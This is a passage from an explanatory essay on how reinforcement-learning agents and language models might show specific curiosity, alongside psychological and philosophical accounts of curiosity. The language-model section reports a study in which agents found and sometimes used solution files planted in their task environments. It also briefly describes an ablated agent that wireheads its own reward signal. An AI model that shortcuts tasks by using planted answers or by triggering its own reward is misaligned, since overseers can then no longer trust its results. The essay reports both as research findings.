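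Ecoffet and colleagues proposed detachment as a hypothesis about why bonus-driven agents did badly on the hardest games. Their algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of places it has reached, returns to one without exploring on the way, and then explores from there. It averaged over 43,000 points in *Montezuma's Revenge* without built-in knowledge of the game, compared with about 11,500 for the best bonus-driven agents at the time. In a follow-up, *First return, then explore* (2020), a simulated robot had to put an object on a shelf. An agent with a count-based bonus found far fewer distinct situations than Go-Explore and never earned a reward, although it ran for much longer.

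These comparisons do not isolate the effect of detachment, because Go-Explore could reset the simulator to a saved state instead of travelling back to it. Detachment is also weak evidence that bonuses cannot produce specific curiosity. It harms coverage, but Ady and colleagues concede that specific curiosity doesn't aim to cover a whole frontier. People lose track of their questions too, which is why transience is on the list.

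A deeper objection is that the algorithm attaches reward to states of the environment, while a curious person wants to change what she knows. An agent that bumped into a closed door can choose differently the next time it meets one, because closed doors recur. Knowledge doesn't recur in that way. Once someone has learned who the murderer in a novel is, she can't go back to wondering. Ady and colleagues therefore distinguish the state of the environment from the learner's knowledge state. Someone who hears a floorboard creak may step on it five times to be sure that the board is the cause. The floor is in the same state each time, but her knowledge changes, and her reason for stepping on the board disappears when she is sure. A reward tied to the state of the floor can't reflect this.

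### Long routes and first visits

These objections are strongest against an agent that gets a bonus on arrival and learns from it slowly. But a bonus, like any reward, raises the value of the steps that lead to it, so an agent that has learned these values will cross nineteen dull squares to open a distant chest.

*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) describes behaviour of this kind as "planning to learn". In its example, an agent starts in the middle of a row of seven states and has three steps. The far left end gives a small reward that the agent knows about, and the reward at the far right end is unknown. The first two steps to the right earn nothing and reveal nothing, so the agent has to plan all three to learn what is at the end. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) has a diver who can learn whether a distant cell on the seabed holds treasure or a bomb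 only by steering the right way at every step. After one visit she knows whether to return or stay away. To an observer, a long journey to settle one question would look much like specific curiosity. Both papers use randomly varied value estimates instead of a bonus, but a bonus can have a similar effect. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) train one network to pass a novelty signal back along the routes that lead to it, so that the agent can estimate how much novelty it can reach from its current state. Their agent reached new states more effectively than strong rival methods.

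The objection about timing has an answer as well. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, agree that an ordinary bonus works only retroactively. They add the bonus to the agent's estimate of an action's value instead of to the reward. Like random network distillation, their algorithm trains copies of fixed random networks, but it uses several, and each assigns a number to every action in every state. The bonus is the largest error that any copy makes:

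$$b(s,a) = \max_i \big|\hat{f}_i(s,a) - f_i(s,a)\big|$$

The networks produce an output for any action, including one the agent has never tried. The copies have had no training on untried actions and are likely to be wrong about them, so these actions look attractive to the agent before its first attempt. The algorithm also trains the copies the way agents learn values, so the error for an action reflects errors in the places it leads to. On several standard test problems, this agent learned faster than one with random network distillation.

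These methods let an agent make a long trip to somewhere it has never been, but the agent still isn't seeking any particular unknown. If a second, equally unfamiliar chest were ten steps away, the agent would go to that one first.

### A key in one of two boxes

An information-gain bonus is much more like a question if the designer specifies what the information is about. Suppose a key is in one of two closed boxes and the agent's bonus is the information it gains about the key's location. If the agent considers the boxes equally likely, its uncertainty is 1 bit. Opening the left box removes all of that uncertainty, even if the box is empty, because the key must then be in the right one. The expected bonus is therefore 1 bit.

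Now suppose the agent is 90% sure the key is on the left. If it opens the left box and finds the key, it learns only $\log_2(1/0.9)$, or 0.15 bits. If the box is empty, it learns $\log_2(1/0.1)$, or 3.32 bits. The expected gain is 0.47 bits, so the box is still worth opening, but less than half as much as before.

| What the agent is about to do | Expected information gain about the key | Count-based bonus, $1/\sqrt{N}$ |
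|---|---|---|
| Open the left box at even odds | 1 bit | 1 |
| Open the left box, 90% sure the key is there | 0.47 bits | 1 |
| Open the left box a second time | 0 | 0.71 |
| Open the right box after looking in the left one | 0 | 1 |
| Open a box for the first time after a reliable person has said where the key is | 0 | 1 |

The two bonuses have different units, so only their patterns can be compared. An agent with the information bonus does not open the boxes once it has been told where the key is. The count-based agent still goes to the unopened box, just as it would still open the last chapter of the detective novel.

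The information bonus is the same however the agent finds out where the key is. Being told removes 1 bit of uncertainty, just as looking does, so the agent has as much reason to ask as to look. At even odds, a hint that is right 80% of the time provides 0.28 bits, and looking in the box afterwards provides the remaining 0.72. The expected total is 1 bit by any route, and once the agent knows the answer, the bonus is zero. This bonus therefore gives the agent a particular unknown to resolve and a point at which to stop.

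It also answers the objection about knowledge states, since a designer can include the agent's beliefs in its state. Standing before the boxes without knowing where the key is then counts as a different state from standing there and knowing, and has a different value. The agent will never be ignorant about this key again, but it can apply what it learned about being unsure between two boxes when it meets other keys in other boxes.

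An algorithm can even compute the bonus before the agent acts. Shyam and colleagues do so with a group of $N$ models, rewarding disagreement between their predictions, as some of the remedies for the noisy TV do. If $P_i$ is the prediction of model $i$ and $H$ is entropy, the expected gain is

$$u(s,a) = H\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i P_i\Big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i H(P_i)$$

If one model is certain the left box holds the key and another is certain it doesn't, their average prediction is 50–50, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction alone has an entropy of 0, so $u$ is 1 − 0 = 1. For a fair coin toss, both models predict 50–50, so $u$ is 1 − 1 = 0. The agent uses $u$ as the reward in a simulated environment, plans there, then carries out the plan. In a chain of 50 states, with the controls randomly reversed in about half the states, this agent had tried everything in about 15 episodes. Two reactive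 agents had covered about 40% after 60 episodes.

However, such a bonus produces specific curiosity only if the agent's beliefs respond to every kind of evidence. Shyam and colleagues' models learn from the results of the agent's own actions. If someone announced where the key was but the models didn't receive that information, their predictions would still disagree, and the agent would open the box anyway.

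The larger difficulty is that the question comes from the designer. Shyam and colleagues reward information about the environment as a whole, so their agent goes wherever it can learn most. If a bag beside the boxes held a marble of one of eight equally likely colours, looking in the bag would yield 3 bits, and the agent would prefer that to looking for the key. To make the agent look for the key, the designer has to restrict the bonus to information about the key. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) describes how people, even young children, explore by first thinking of possible answers and then doing whatever is most likely to tell them apart. The bonus covers only the second step. The designer supplies the possible answers, as Ady and colleagues also had to do for the grid-world agent they built to show specific curiosity.

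The bonus does less well at producing the other three properties. Whether the agent would seek out new questions depends on whether the bonus counts lost information. Suppose there is a button that secretly puts the key back in a random box. If the bonus rewards every bit gained and ignores bits lost, the agent can press the button, look, and receive 1 bit of reward every two steps forever. In a crude way, it then makes itself ignorant for the sake of finding out, as a reader of mysteries does, but it is also much like an agent watching a noisy TV. If the bonus is instead the net change in uncertainty, pressing the button loses 1 bit of reward and looking returns it one step later at a discount, so the agent leaves the button alone and never seeks a new question.

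The formula includes neither transience nor coherent learning. If a larger bonus draws the agent away from the key, the bonus for the key is the same when the agent returns, though a person might have lost interest by then. One bit of information about the key also counts the same as one bit about something unrelated to anything the agent knows.

### What the bonus rewards and what the agent pursues

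What an agent pursues depends on the values or policy it has learned, and these may differ from what the bonus currently rewards.

Even if a bonus ends when the agent has the answer, the agent may not stop then. One reason is that its estimate of an action's value takes time to fall. Suppose opening a box has earned a bonus of 1 so reliably that the agent values the action at 1, and the bonus then drops to 0 because there is nothing left to learn. If each further opening moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 0, the agent has to open the box 22 more times before the estimate falls below 0.1. Shyam and colleagues call this over-commitment. A neural network may also stop adapting altogether. When Diaz-Bone and colleagues trained an agent to explore a U-shaped maze with no task reward, a growing share of the network's neurons became almost inactive and the agent eventually stalled. It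 kept exploring if the researchers regularly moved some of the network's settings part of the way back to random values.

Conversely, a general bonus can produce an agent with a narrow aim. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, trained policies on several games, including Mastermind. The player guesses a hidden code of coloured pegs and after each guess learns how many pegs have the right colour and how many are also in the right place. With four pegs and six colours there are 1,296 possible codes, or about 10.3 bits of uncertainty. The researchers first trained a model to predict the feedback and then froze it. They rewarded the policy for guesses whose results improved the model's predictions, and gave it no reward for finding the code.

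Each game had a new code, and the algorithm calculated the rewards only after the game was over. During a game, the policy could use only its earlier guesses and the feedback. It still narrowed down the code about as well as a policy that the researchers had trained directly for the task. A reward for learning in general therefore produced an agent that looks for a particular code in each game.

The choice of reward mattered when the feedback was unreliable. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that the expected surprise of an observation equals the information it gives about the environment's hidden settings plus irreducible randomness. Ordinary Mastermind has no such randomness, so rewarding surprise worked as well as rewarding learning. In a version where the game scrambled pegs of one colour before scoring them, the policy trained on surprise did worse than random guessing, while policies trained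 on improvement in prediction still did well. They also prove that no reward calculated from a finite number of such a model's predictions matches information gain in every environment. The method suits cases like the two boxes, where an action's result depends on the hidden fact and not on what the agent did before.

It isn't clear how far the trained policy has specific curiosity. Every game poses the same kind of question, so the policy may have learned a code-breaking routine that wouldn't help with an unfamiliar puzzle. Elmoznino and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to the true code after the final guess. This shows that the policy collects the right evidence, but not whether it would lose interest if someone told it the code halfway through.

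### Do language models look for what they are missing?

The difference between signal and pursuit matters more for language models, which often look things up and ask questions even though their training usually includes no curiosity bonus. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents follow up on useful information they didn't expect. They put complete solutions in the environments of three sets of computer tasks, for example as a file named "solution" in the agent's working folder. On one set of command-line tasks, agents came across the file in 79–81% of attempts but read or ran it in only 37–50%. On a set of everyday tasks such as managing email, a help page advertised a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". The model gpt-oss-120b saw this page in 97.5% of attempts and used the command in 0.5%.

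An agent that wanted to know how to do the task should have looked. A model might also ignore such a file because using it seems like cheating, and the experiment can't rule that out. But on the command-line tasks, gpt-oss-120b used the solutions it had seen 18% of the time when it reasoned briefly and 46% when it reasoned at length, so at least part of the neglect was probably inattention. The three models in the study date from 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

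Training affected how often the agents followed up. Engländer and colleagues trained one copy of a model on a narrow set of everyday tasks and another on a broader set of command-line tasks. On the everyday tasks, the narrowly trained copy succeeded more often at the first attempt (44% against 35%) but was less likely to use the hidden solution at least once in ten attempts (27% against 42%).

Questions that models ask in conversation are another possible sign. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) sorted the questions that language models asked people in four public collections of conversations. Questions classed as curious tended to be followed by livelier conversation, though the strength of this link varied between collections. Another language model did the sorting and, according to the paper, may confuse curiosity with uncertainty or with simply continuing the task. A model that asks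 which city a user lives in so that it can give a weather forecast is seeking specific information, but only for the sake of the forecast.

Amayuelas and colleagues suggest a test that separates the two. Researchers give an agent a choice between actions that are about equally useful for its task and see whether it prefers the more informative one. If the agent has a built-in signal for learning, the preference should disappear when they switch the signal off. Amayuelas and colleagues think few current language-model agents would meet their full set of conditions. Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights between episodes, so it can't revise the model's predictions in response to what the agent has just seen. The model's predictions do improve as it reads more text, but Amayuelas and colleagues argue that it doesn't ordinarily choose the actions that would improve them most. They add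 that when a system's workings are hidden and it hasn't been tested, the right conclusion is that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in it, not that it has none.

They also describe AutoDiscovery, a system that uses something close to the bonus for the key. It asks a language model how strongly it believes a hypothesis, runs an experiment on real data, and asks again. The shift in belief is the reward that guides the search through further hypotheses. Each reward concerns one stated hypothesis, and repeating an experiment should earn little once the model has accepted the result. But larger shifts earn larger rewards, so the system favours results that overturn what the model believed, much as an empty left box gave 3.32 bits and a full one 0.15. AutoDiscovery chooses which questions to pursue without a research goal from its users, though only within datasets that people have given it.

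## What has been built to show specific curiosity, and what does it do?

Ady and colleagues built a small agent to see whether a machine could combine three of the five properties of specific curiosity: going directly to an answer, losing interest once it has the answer, and learning to like places that raise questions. They modelled it on a reader who finishes a novel and goes straight back to the bookshop. She doesn't want the same book again, because she knows how it ends, but she has learned that the shop is a good place to become curious.

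### A bookshop on a grid

The agent moves around a grid of 11 by 11 squares. At each step it can stay where it is or move up, diagonally up, left or right, but not down. If it goes off the top edge, it reappears in the middle of the bottom row, its home. The centre square is the bookshop. Whenever the agent is there, a module that Ady and colleagues wrote by hand picks one of nine squares in the second row from the top as a target. Reaching the target stands for finding the answer. Because the agent can move diagonally, all nine targets are four moves from the centre. There is no task reward.

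The agent uses two sets of values. One, $V$, lasts for the whole run and starts at zero everywhere. The other, $V_{\text{curious}}$, matters only while there is a target. At each step the algorithm does the following:

1. If the agent is on the centre square, the module picks a target, and the algorithm computes $V_{\text{curious}}$ for every square.
2. If there is a target, the agent moves to the neighbouring square with the highest $V_{\text{curious}}$. If there is none, it usually moves to the neighbouring square with the highest $V$, but one time in five it chooses at random.
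3. The algorithm updates $V$ for the square the agent has just left.
4. If the agent has reached the target, the algorithm deletes the target and sets $V_{\text{curious}}$ back to zero everywhere.

To compute $V_{\text{curious}}$, the algorithm gives the agent a reward of −1 for every move until it is on the target, and discounts each later move by a further factor of 0.9. It uses a complete map of the grid to find the best possible total from every square. The centre is four moves from the target, so its value is $-(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = -3.439$. The values along the way are −2.71, −1.9 and −1, and the target has a value of 0. An agent that always moves to the neighbouring square with the highest value therefore takes the shortest route.

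### How the agent comes to prefer the shop

When an ordinary agent leaves a square $x$ and enters $x'$, it compares its old estimate $V(x)$ with the reward $R$ plus the discounted value of the new square. Ady and colleagues add one term to that comparison:

$$\delta = R + \gamma V(x') - [V(x) + V_{\text{curious}}(x)]$$

The algorithm then adds $\alpha\delta$ to $V(x)$, where $\alpha$ is 0.01 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. On the agent's first move from the centre, $R$, $V(x)$ and $V(x')$ are all zero and $V_{\text{curious}}(x)$ is −3.439. Subtracting $V_{\text{curious}}(x)$ gives $\delta = 3.439$, so the centre's lasting value rises from 0 to 0.034. The next three squares on the route gain 0.027, 0.019 and 0.010. The target gains nothing, because the algorithm sets $V_{\text{curious}}$ to zero before the agent leaves it.

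After that the agent wanders until it comes next to a square that has gained value. In one run that Ady and colleagues describe in detail, the agent returned to the centre at step 16, and the square it came from gained $0.01 \times 0.9 \times 0.034$, or about 0.0003. The next time the agent reaches that square, the square before it gains a little value. Each visit to the shop lengthens the trail of squares with value by one, until the trail reaches the agent's home.

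Ady and colleagues describe the cost of moving in two conflicting ways. In their listing of the algorithm, the move into the target is free. In a separate equation, that move costs 1 and only moves out of the target are free. Following the listing would change the centre's starting value from −3.439 to −2.71. The figures above follow the equation because it reproduces the value of 0.0003 that Ady and colleagues report for the square next to the centre, while the listing gives 0.0002. The match isn't conclusive, because neither version produces the value of 0.315 that they report for the centre after a single visit in a later test.

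They write that the extra term came "from intuition more than a strong theoretical underpinning". Moving it to the front of the formula makes its effect clearer:

$$\delta = [R - V_{\text{curious}}(x)] + \gamma V(x') - V(x)$$

This is the ordinary learning rule with a bonus of $-V_{\text{curious}}(x)$. The agent's long-term learning therefore comes from a term that is arithmetically a bonus, although Ady and colleagues present the agent as an alternative to bonuses. Unlike the usual bonuses, this one rewards the agent for having an open question, however familiar the square is, and stops when the agent reaches the answer. It also doesn't guide the agent to the answer, since $V_{\text{curious}}$ does that separately.

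Read as a bonus, the term gives the agent 1 for leaving the shop with a question whose answer is one move away, and 6.5 if the answer is ten moves away. As a side effect, if there were two shops that it visited equally often, the agent would come to prefer the one with the more distant answers. The grid has only one shop, so this never affects the agent's behaviour.

### What the agent did

Ady and colleagues ran the agent 30 times for 5,000 steps each. Averaged over all runs, the centre had the highest lasting value of any square, and the values of the target squares stayed close to zero. The agent mostly visited the centre and the squares between there and its home.

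In her thesis, Ady reports that the agent reached an average of 363 targets per run. The shortest round trip is 11 moves: four to the target, two to go off the top edge and five from home to the centre. A perfect agent would therefore reach 455 targets in 5,000 steps, and this one reached about 80% as many despite making some moves at random.

The agent thus learned to seek out the place where questions arise rather than the places where they are answered. A bonus for arriving at the target would instead have raised the value of the target squares. The other two properties, the direct route and the loss of interest, are less of a finding because Ady and colleagues wrote them into the algorithm. They remark that it is unsurprising to see both in the agent's behaviour.

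### Removing one property at a time

They then removed each property in turn and repeated the experiment.

| Version of the agent | Average number of targets reached per run | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 362.9 | Went back and forth between shop and targets |
| No direct route | 1.2 | Circled in an arbitrary part of the grid |
| No loss of interest | 1.0 | Stayed on its first target for the other 4,996 steps |
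| No extra term in the learning rule | 54.2 | Went straight to targets but found the shop only by chance |
| No $V_{\text{curious}}$ at all | 22.3 | Wandered at random |
| Rewards instead of costs | 368.3 | Behaved almost exactly like the complete agent |

The agent without a direct route reached no target in nearly half of its runs and did worse than one that wandered at random. It always chose its moves by $V$. While a question was open, every square it left gained value, so it kept going back to the squares it had just visited. Reaching the target would have ended the bonus. Ady and colleagues compare this to wireheading, in which an agent triggers its own reward signal without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The complete agent avoids this because $V$ doesn't affect its moves while a question is open.

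The agent that stayed interested in the target after reaching it looks like an extreme form of the agent stuck at the noisy TV. Ady and colleagues warn against this comparison because most bonuses fade with repeated visits, but this agent's attraction to the target never faded.

For the last version in the table, Ady and colleagues replaced the costs with a reward of 1 at the target and reversed the sign of the extra term. With the same random choices, this agent behaved identically to the original for 1,071 steps. They conclude that an agent doesn't need an unpleasant state to go through cycles of curiosity. Psychologists disagree about whether curiosity is unpleasant, but on this grid the question makes no difference to behaviour. It might on other grids, where targets are at different distances. With costs, a distant answer makes a shop more attractive, but with rewards a nearby answer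 does, because the reward is discounted less. On this grid, all the targets are equally far away.

### Larger grids

Ady and colleagues also tried grids 101 squares wide or 101 squares tall. The centre, or whichever square served as the shop, had the highest lasting value at the end of every run. But any square that the agent often crossed on its way to an answer also gained value, and on the wide grid these squares included some of the possible targets.

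These squares can trap the agent. In one version of the wide grid, an agent that went off the top reappeared at the bottom of the same column instead of at a fixed home. In one run of this version, the agent visited the shop only twice and spent most of its time in an area it had once crossed on the way to a target. The value of such an area falls very slowly. If neighbouring squares have about the same value, each visit lowers a square's value by 0.1%, so it takes nearly 700 visits to halve it.

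On the tall grid, the agent did better with a shop five squares above its home than with one halfway up, 50 squares away. This is partly because the trail grows by only one square per visit. A round trip to the farther shop takes at least 101 moves, so the agent can make at most 49 trips in a 5,000-step run, which is barely enough to finish the trail even if it never misses the shop. Ady and colleagues compare the fixed home square to a person's home, which regularly brings her back to streets she knows.

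### What the agent takes for granted

In this agent, the hand-written module does the hardest part of being curious, which is noticing that something is unknown and working out where the answer might be. It opens a question whenever the agent is on one particular square, and it gives the location of the answer. Ady and colleagues call the module "oracle-like" and say they wanted to study the three properties without the complications of recognising unknowns.

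A better module would be hard to write because psychologists don't agree on what makes people curious, so a designer would first have to choose a theory. Berlyne thought curiosity came from conflict between incompatible responses. Others whom Ady and colleagues cite think that a person must also find the subject interesting, or must feel able to find the answer.

The agent also has a perfect map, which few real agents have. Because the map doesn't change and the target square holds no information, the agent learns nothing by reaching a target. The algorithm only deletes the target when the agent arrives. This differs from the curiosity of a mystery reader, who learns something new when the murderer is named.

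When the agent stops therefore depends on its location, not on what it knows. If an observation on the way answered its question, it would still carry on to the target. Ady and colleagues' theory allows several ways of finding an answer, such as asking someone who has read the book, but the agent commits to one. The information-gain bonus for finding a key in one of two boxes handles this better because it depends on what the agent knows.

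The agent also can't give up on a target, because it lacks transience, one of the two properties that Ady and colleagues left out. If the module picked a target that the agent couldn't reach, $V_{\text{curious}}$ would be −10 on every square, so no direction would look better than another. The agent would wander, raising the value of every square it left, until it landed on the shop and got a new target. Ady and colleagues note that people can also become curious about things they will never find out, such as whether a teapot is orbiting the Earth.

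They didn't test the agent against bonus-driven agents. They tried a version in which the pull of the target faded, but left out the results because they thought the two kinds of agent had purposes too different to compare on this grid. They also didn't settle how to balance $V_{\text{curious}}$ against a task reward. The experiment shows that three properties can work together in one program, but not that they help an agent learn.

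### Other agents that pursue targets

Reinforcement learning agents could already pursue something and then stop by using options, which Sutton and colleagues introduced in 1999. An option is a short-term policy with its own stopping condition. Some options end when the agent reaches a goal, and others end when it fails to reach it in a reasonable time. The time limit gives an agent something like transience, which the grid-world agent lacks.

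Go-Explore, which keeps an archive of the places it has reached, also travels directly to a chosen target, but that target is always a place it has already been. When it arrives, it starts exploring with no particular question to answer, whereas the grid-world agent has finished its search by then. Ady and colleagues regard Go-Explore as a useful interim measure because it concentrates on actions that may lead to new states instead of rewarding the agent for staying in them.

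The planning agent of Shyam and colleagues finds what it doesn't know by looking for actions whose results its models disagree about. It learns these models from experience instead of receiving a perfect map. Reaching a target changes the models, and they stop disagreeing once they have learned what happens there. The agent can also distinguish what it hasn't yet learned from what is random. When Shyam and colleagues replaced one end of their chain of 50 states with a trap that behaved at random, the agent explored more slowly but still finished.

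Shyam and colleagues also tested how much of this depends on planning. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot explored a U-shaped maze. One version planned in a simulated environment, with disagreement between its models as the reward. Another used the same measure of disagreement but learned only from experience it had already collected, as agents with ordinary bonuses do. The planning version reached the far end of the maze in 40 episodes, by which time the versions without planning were about halfway. In a second experiment, a simulated robot called Half Cheetah first explored without a task, and the researchers then used its models to teach it to run and do flips. Models from planned exploration produced better results.

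Unlike the grid-world agent, this agent does not commit to a single question. It replans often and will drop one unknown for another that promises more information. It also doesn't learn to prefer places that have raised questions in the past. Once its models agree about a place, it has no reason to return, even if new puzzles often appear there. It should be possible to combine the two designs. Disagreement between learned models could replace the hand-written module, and the grid-world agent's rules could keep the agent on that disagreement until it was settled.

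Most agents that pursue goals choose from goals like those they have already encountered. According to Ady and colleagues, IMAGINE, a system Colas and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes up new goals by combining words in new ways. For example, an agent that understands "open the red box" and "lift the blue cup" has the words to form the goal "open the blue box".

Ady and colleagues see this as a step towards forming a concept of something unknown from familiar concepts. It is only a step because an agent with the goal of opening the blue box can specify in advance exactly what success will look like, while an agent that wants to know what is in the box can't and has to recognise the answer when it sees it.

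### Questions from language models

According to the *Funded researchers* page of HIIT, a Finnish research institute, Ady now works at Aalto University, and her recent work still aims to bring the benefits of specific curiosity to machine learners. Other researchers have meanwhile worked on the missing module using language models, which, unlike the grid-world agent, can easily put into words something they don't know.

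Some of this research sorts the questions models ask into types that resemble specific and diversive curiosity. *What Makes a Question Curious?* distinguishes questions about missing information, such as "What information would help you decide?", from questions that widen the options, such as "What other approaches might be worth considering?" It puts requests for a missing file or a required format in a third class, since a model needs those details just to carry out its task.

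*CuriousTogether* (2026) studies groups of language-model agents that work on problems together. It counts a question as generic if it is very similar to questions about other problems or matches a stock phrase like "What do you think?", and as specific otherwise. In tasks that required knowledge and reasoning, most questions were specific, and agents used them to check or refine their reasoning. In tasks that called for novelty, the share of specific questions varied. But "specific" here means that the question fits the problem. An agent could ask a specific question, ignore the reply and ask it again, and both questions would still count as specific. To show specific curiosity, a study would also have to track what the agent does to get the answer and whether it stops asking once it has one.

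Amayuelas and colleagues discuss systems that do act on their questions. One, WorldLLM, keeps hypotheses in ordinary language about how its environment responds to actions, and revises them as results come in. It has no task reward, and a bonus based on its hypotheses determines what it tries next. The version that worked best used prediction error. Another, SENSEI, learns a model of its environment and explores where the model is most uncertain.

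Both systems learn something when they reach a target, unlike the grid-world agent. Amayuelas and colleagues, who don't cite Ady's work, require a curious system's predictions to improve through what it observes. They would not count the grid-world agent as curious, because its map is already perfect and its predictions can't improve. Their example of a curious agent investigates a new material. It keeps several competing hypotheses, predicts what each experiment would show under each hypothesis, and runs the experiment that best tells them apart.

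Getting a system to choose for itself what to investigate is considered an unsolved problem. People specify the environment that WorldLLM's hypotheses describe, and SENSEI's measure of what is interesting is fixed before it starts exploring. AutoDiscovery comes closest, but it is limited to datasets that people have selected.

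## Why do some writers deny that diversive curiosity is curiosity?

The phrase "diversive curiosity" implies that a bored person's search for stimulation is a kind of curiosity. Berlyne did not think it was, and other psychologists and philosophers have since doubted it too. If they are right, an agent whose exploration has no particular object may not be curious.

Few writers explicitly deny that diversive curiosity is curiosity. Berlyne did, George Loewenstein doubted that it was but later changed his position, and the philosopher Ilhan Inan distinguished it from the state he wanted to analyse. Other philosophers define curiosity as a wish to have a question answered, which seems to exclude diversive curiosity.

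### Berlyne and Loewenstein

Berlyne defined curiosity as discomfort from missing information. He thought diversive exploration had other motives, so he did not count it as curiosity.

Berlyne and his colleagues were testing this idea of discomfort at the time. They showed people blurred pictures and let them press a key to see another picture. In the preliminary results, a sharp version of the same picture was a better reward than a sharp picture of something else. People who only wanted a better picture would have had no reason to prefer the same one. The reward seemed to be greatest when the first picture was moderately blurred, which leaves room for many guesses. The experiment supports Berlyne's claim that missing information creates a motive of its own, but it doesn't show that the wish for variety is too different to be called curiosity.

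In *The psychology of curiosity*, Loewenstein (1994) described curiosity as a deprivation that arises when a person perceives a gap in what she knows or understands. The man who left his detective novel on a bus perceives such a gap, but the bored woman in the bookshop doesn't, because she is only missing something to do. Ady and colleagues list this article and a 2014 work by Markey and Loewenstein among works that question whether diversive curiosity is a form of curiosity.

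Loewenstein also complained that earlier theories could not explain why people voluntarily seek out curiosity, but his own theory has trouble explaining this too. If curiosity is a deprivation, it is unclear why people would choose to become curious by buying a mystery novel.

Golman and Loewenstein (2014), in *Curiosity, Information Gaps, and the Utility of Knowledge*, turned the idea of a gap into a formal model. At any moment a person has a limited number of questions in mind. She gives each possible answer a probability and each question a certain amount of attention. Her curiosity about a question is how much better off she would expect to be if she knew the answer and her attention stayed the same:

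$$D = \sum_{A} \pi(A)\,u(\pi^{A}, w) - u(\pi, w)$$

Here $\pi$ stands for her present beliefs, $\pi(A)$ for the probability she assigns to answer $A$, and $\pi^{A}$ for her beliefs after learning that $A$ is correct. The attention she gives each question is $w$, and $u$ measures how good it is to be in a given state of mind.

Suppose she doesn't mind which answer is true, and her discomfort from uncertainty equals its size in bits times the attention she gives the question. If there are two equally likely suspects and her attention is 3, then $u$ is −3 now and 0 once she knows, so her curiosity is 3. With four equally likely suspects and the same attention, it is 6. She gives no attention to a question that has never occurred to her, so her curiosity about it is zero.

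In this model, the bored woman has no curiosity until something in the shop raises a question. Golman and Loewenstein mention an unusual case that their formula does not cover. Someone who decides to read a whodunit may expect it to raise a question without knowing what the question will be.

In a later chapter, *The Desire for Knowledge and Wisdom*, Golman and Loewenstein accept diversive curiosity as a form of curiosity, describing it as "exploration of the unknown without a specific informational goal in mind". On their view, specific curiosity aims to fill gaps in knowledge, and diversive curiosity aims to open them. Their example is a bird-watcher who would rather notice a new songbird and learn its name than remain unaware of it. Before she noticed the bird, she had no gap to bother her, so a wish to fill one can't explain her preference. They conclude that becoming aware of a meaningful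 question can be valuable in itself.

Loewenstein therefore came to accept diversive curiosity, but in the newer sense of an interest in learning something new. The chapter doesn't commit him to counting the relief of boredom as curiosity. Golman and Loewenstein also acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict what causes diversive curiosity or how strong it will be.

### Inan's concepts of the unknown

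Inan's position is harder to classify. According to Phillips's *Curiosity* (2015), a review of several books on the subject, Inan's 2012 book separates "instinctive" or "behavioural" curiosity, which covers novelty seeking, sensation seeking and exploratory behaviour, from "conceptual" curiosity, a mental state that requires certain cognitive and linguistic abilities. A bored person's search for stimulation belongs with the instinctive kind. Inan still calls that kind curiosity, but his theory is about the conceptual kind. In an essay for the Croatian Journal of Philosophy's *Symposium on Themes from Work of Ilhan Inan* (2016), he notes that people use the word in different ways and says again that he does not mean a drive or a form of behaviour.

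Conceptual curiosity requires both interest and an inostensible concept, which is a concept of something one does not know. Inan imagines a newspaper reader who reads in a headline that the head of UEFA, the governing body of European football, is under investigation, realizes that she doesn't know who that is, and doesn't bother to read the article. She has the concept but isn't curious, because she isn't interested. Phillips reports that Inan also separates curiosity from wonder, since a person can marvel at thunder without being curious about its cause.

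The bored woman in the bookshop can easily form a concept of something unknown, such as "the most gripping book in this shop", but she doesn't much want to know which book that is. If the bookseller told her the title and said it had sold out, she would know the answer but be just as bored.

The philosopher Danilo Šuster argues in the same symposium that people can be curious before they have a suitable concept. Scientists sometimes collect data without a clear plan, hoping to find something useful, which critics call a fishing expedition. Šuster also discusses a novel by Stanislaw Lem in which researchers study a stream of particles from space. They spend two years mostly trying to work out what to ask about it, and never establish whether it is a message or a natural phenomenon. They could coin a description such as "the meaning of the signal", but Šuster thinks this would only name their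 puzzle.

Inan replies that, strictly, if the question "what are we curious about?" has no definite answer, the person is perplexed or confused but not curious. He is more lenient in practice, because he thinks real scientists who received such a signal could ask what caused it or what kind of phenomenon it was, even if it turned out to be a kind nobody had ever thought of. By that standard, scientists on most fishing expeditions are curious, because they want to know what is in their data. The woman in the bookshop still isn't curious, because she has no such wish to know.

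### Does curiosity need a question?

The philosophers Dennis Whitcomb (2010) and Jane Friedman (2013) proposed that curiosity has a question as its content, much as a belief has a proposition. A detective who believes that Jones is the murderer has an attitude towards that proposition, whereas a curious detective has a desire-like attitude towards the question "who is the murderer?", which moves him to look for the answer.

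In *Curious to Know*, Haziza (2022) defends the older view that curiosity is a desire to know. He limits his definition to curiosity that a question can express, such as curiosity about who won a game or why dogs bark. He suggests that being curious about dogs in general just means wanting to know something about dogs.

These accounts disagree about what a curious mind represents, but both support an argument against diversive curiosity:

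1. Anyone who is curious wants some question answered.
2. Someone who seeks only stimulation does not want any question answered.
3. Therefore, someone who seeks only stimulation is not curious.

One could resist the conclusion by saying that a bored person does have a question, though a vague one. Haziza considers someone who is curious to read from a book without wanting to know anything in particular. He says there is still a question, such as what is in the book, what kind of writing it contains or what it is like to read. The woman in the bookshop might likewise be asking "what is there here?"

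It is hard to say what would answer her question. Some questions need only one good answer. In Haziza's example, someone who wants to know where to buy an Italian newspaper doesn't need a list of every shop that sells one. Others, such as "who came to the party?", can require a complete list. If the woman's question needs only one answer, the first book she sees should satisfy her. If it needs a complete list, she should work through every shelf and be disappointed when she has to leave for her train. But she will stop as soon as she finds a book that entertains her, and she will keep looking even after learning what is in twenty dull ones.

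Another customer might want to know what sort of books the shop sells. Her question is broad, and she can answer it more or less fully, but it is still a question. The reply therefore works for some people who browse, because they have specific curiosity about something broad, but not for those who only want to be entertained.

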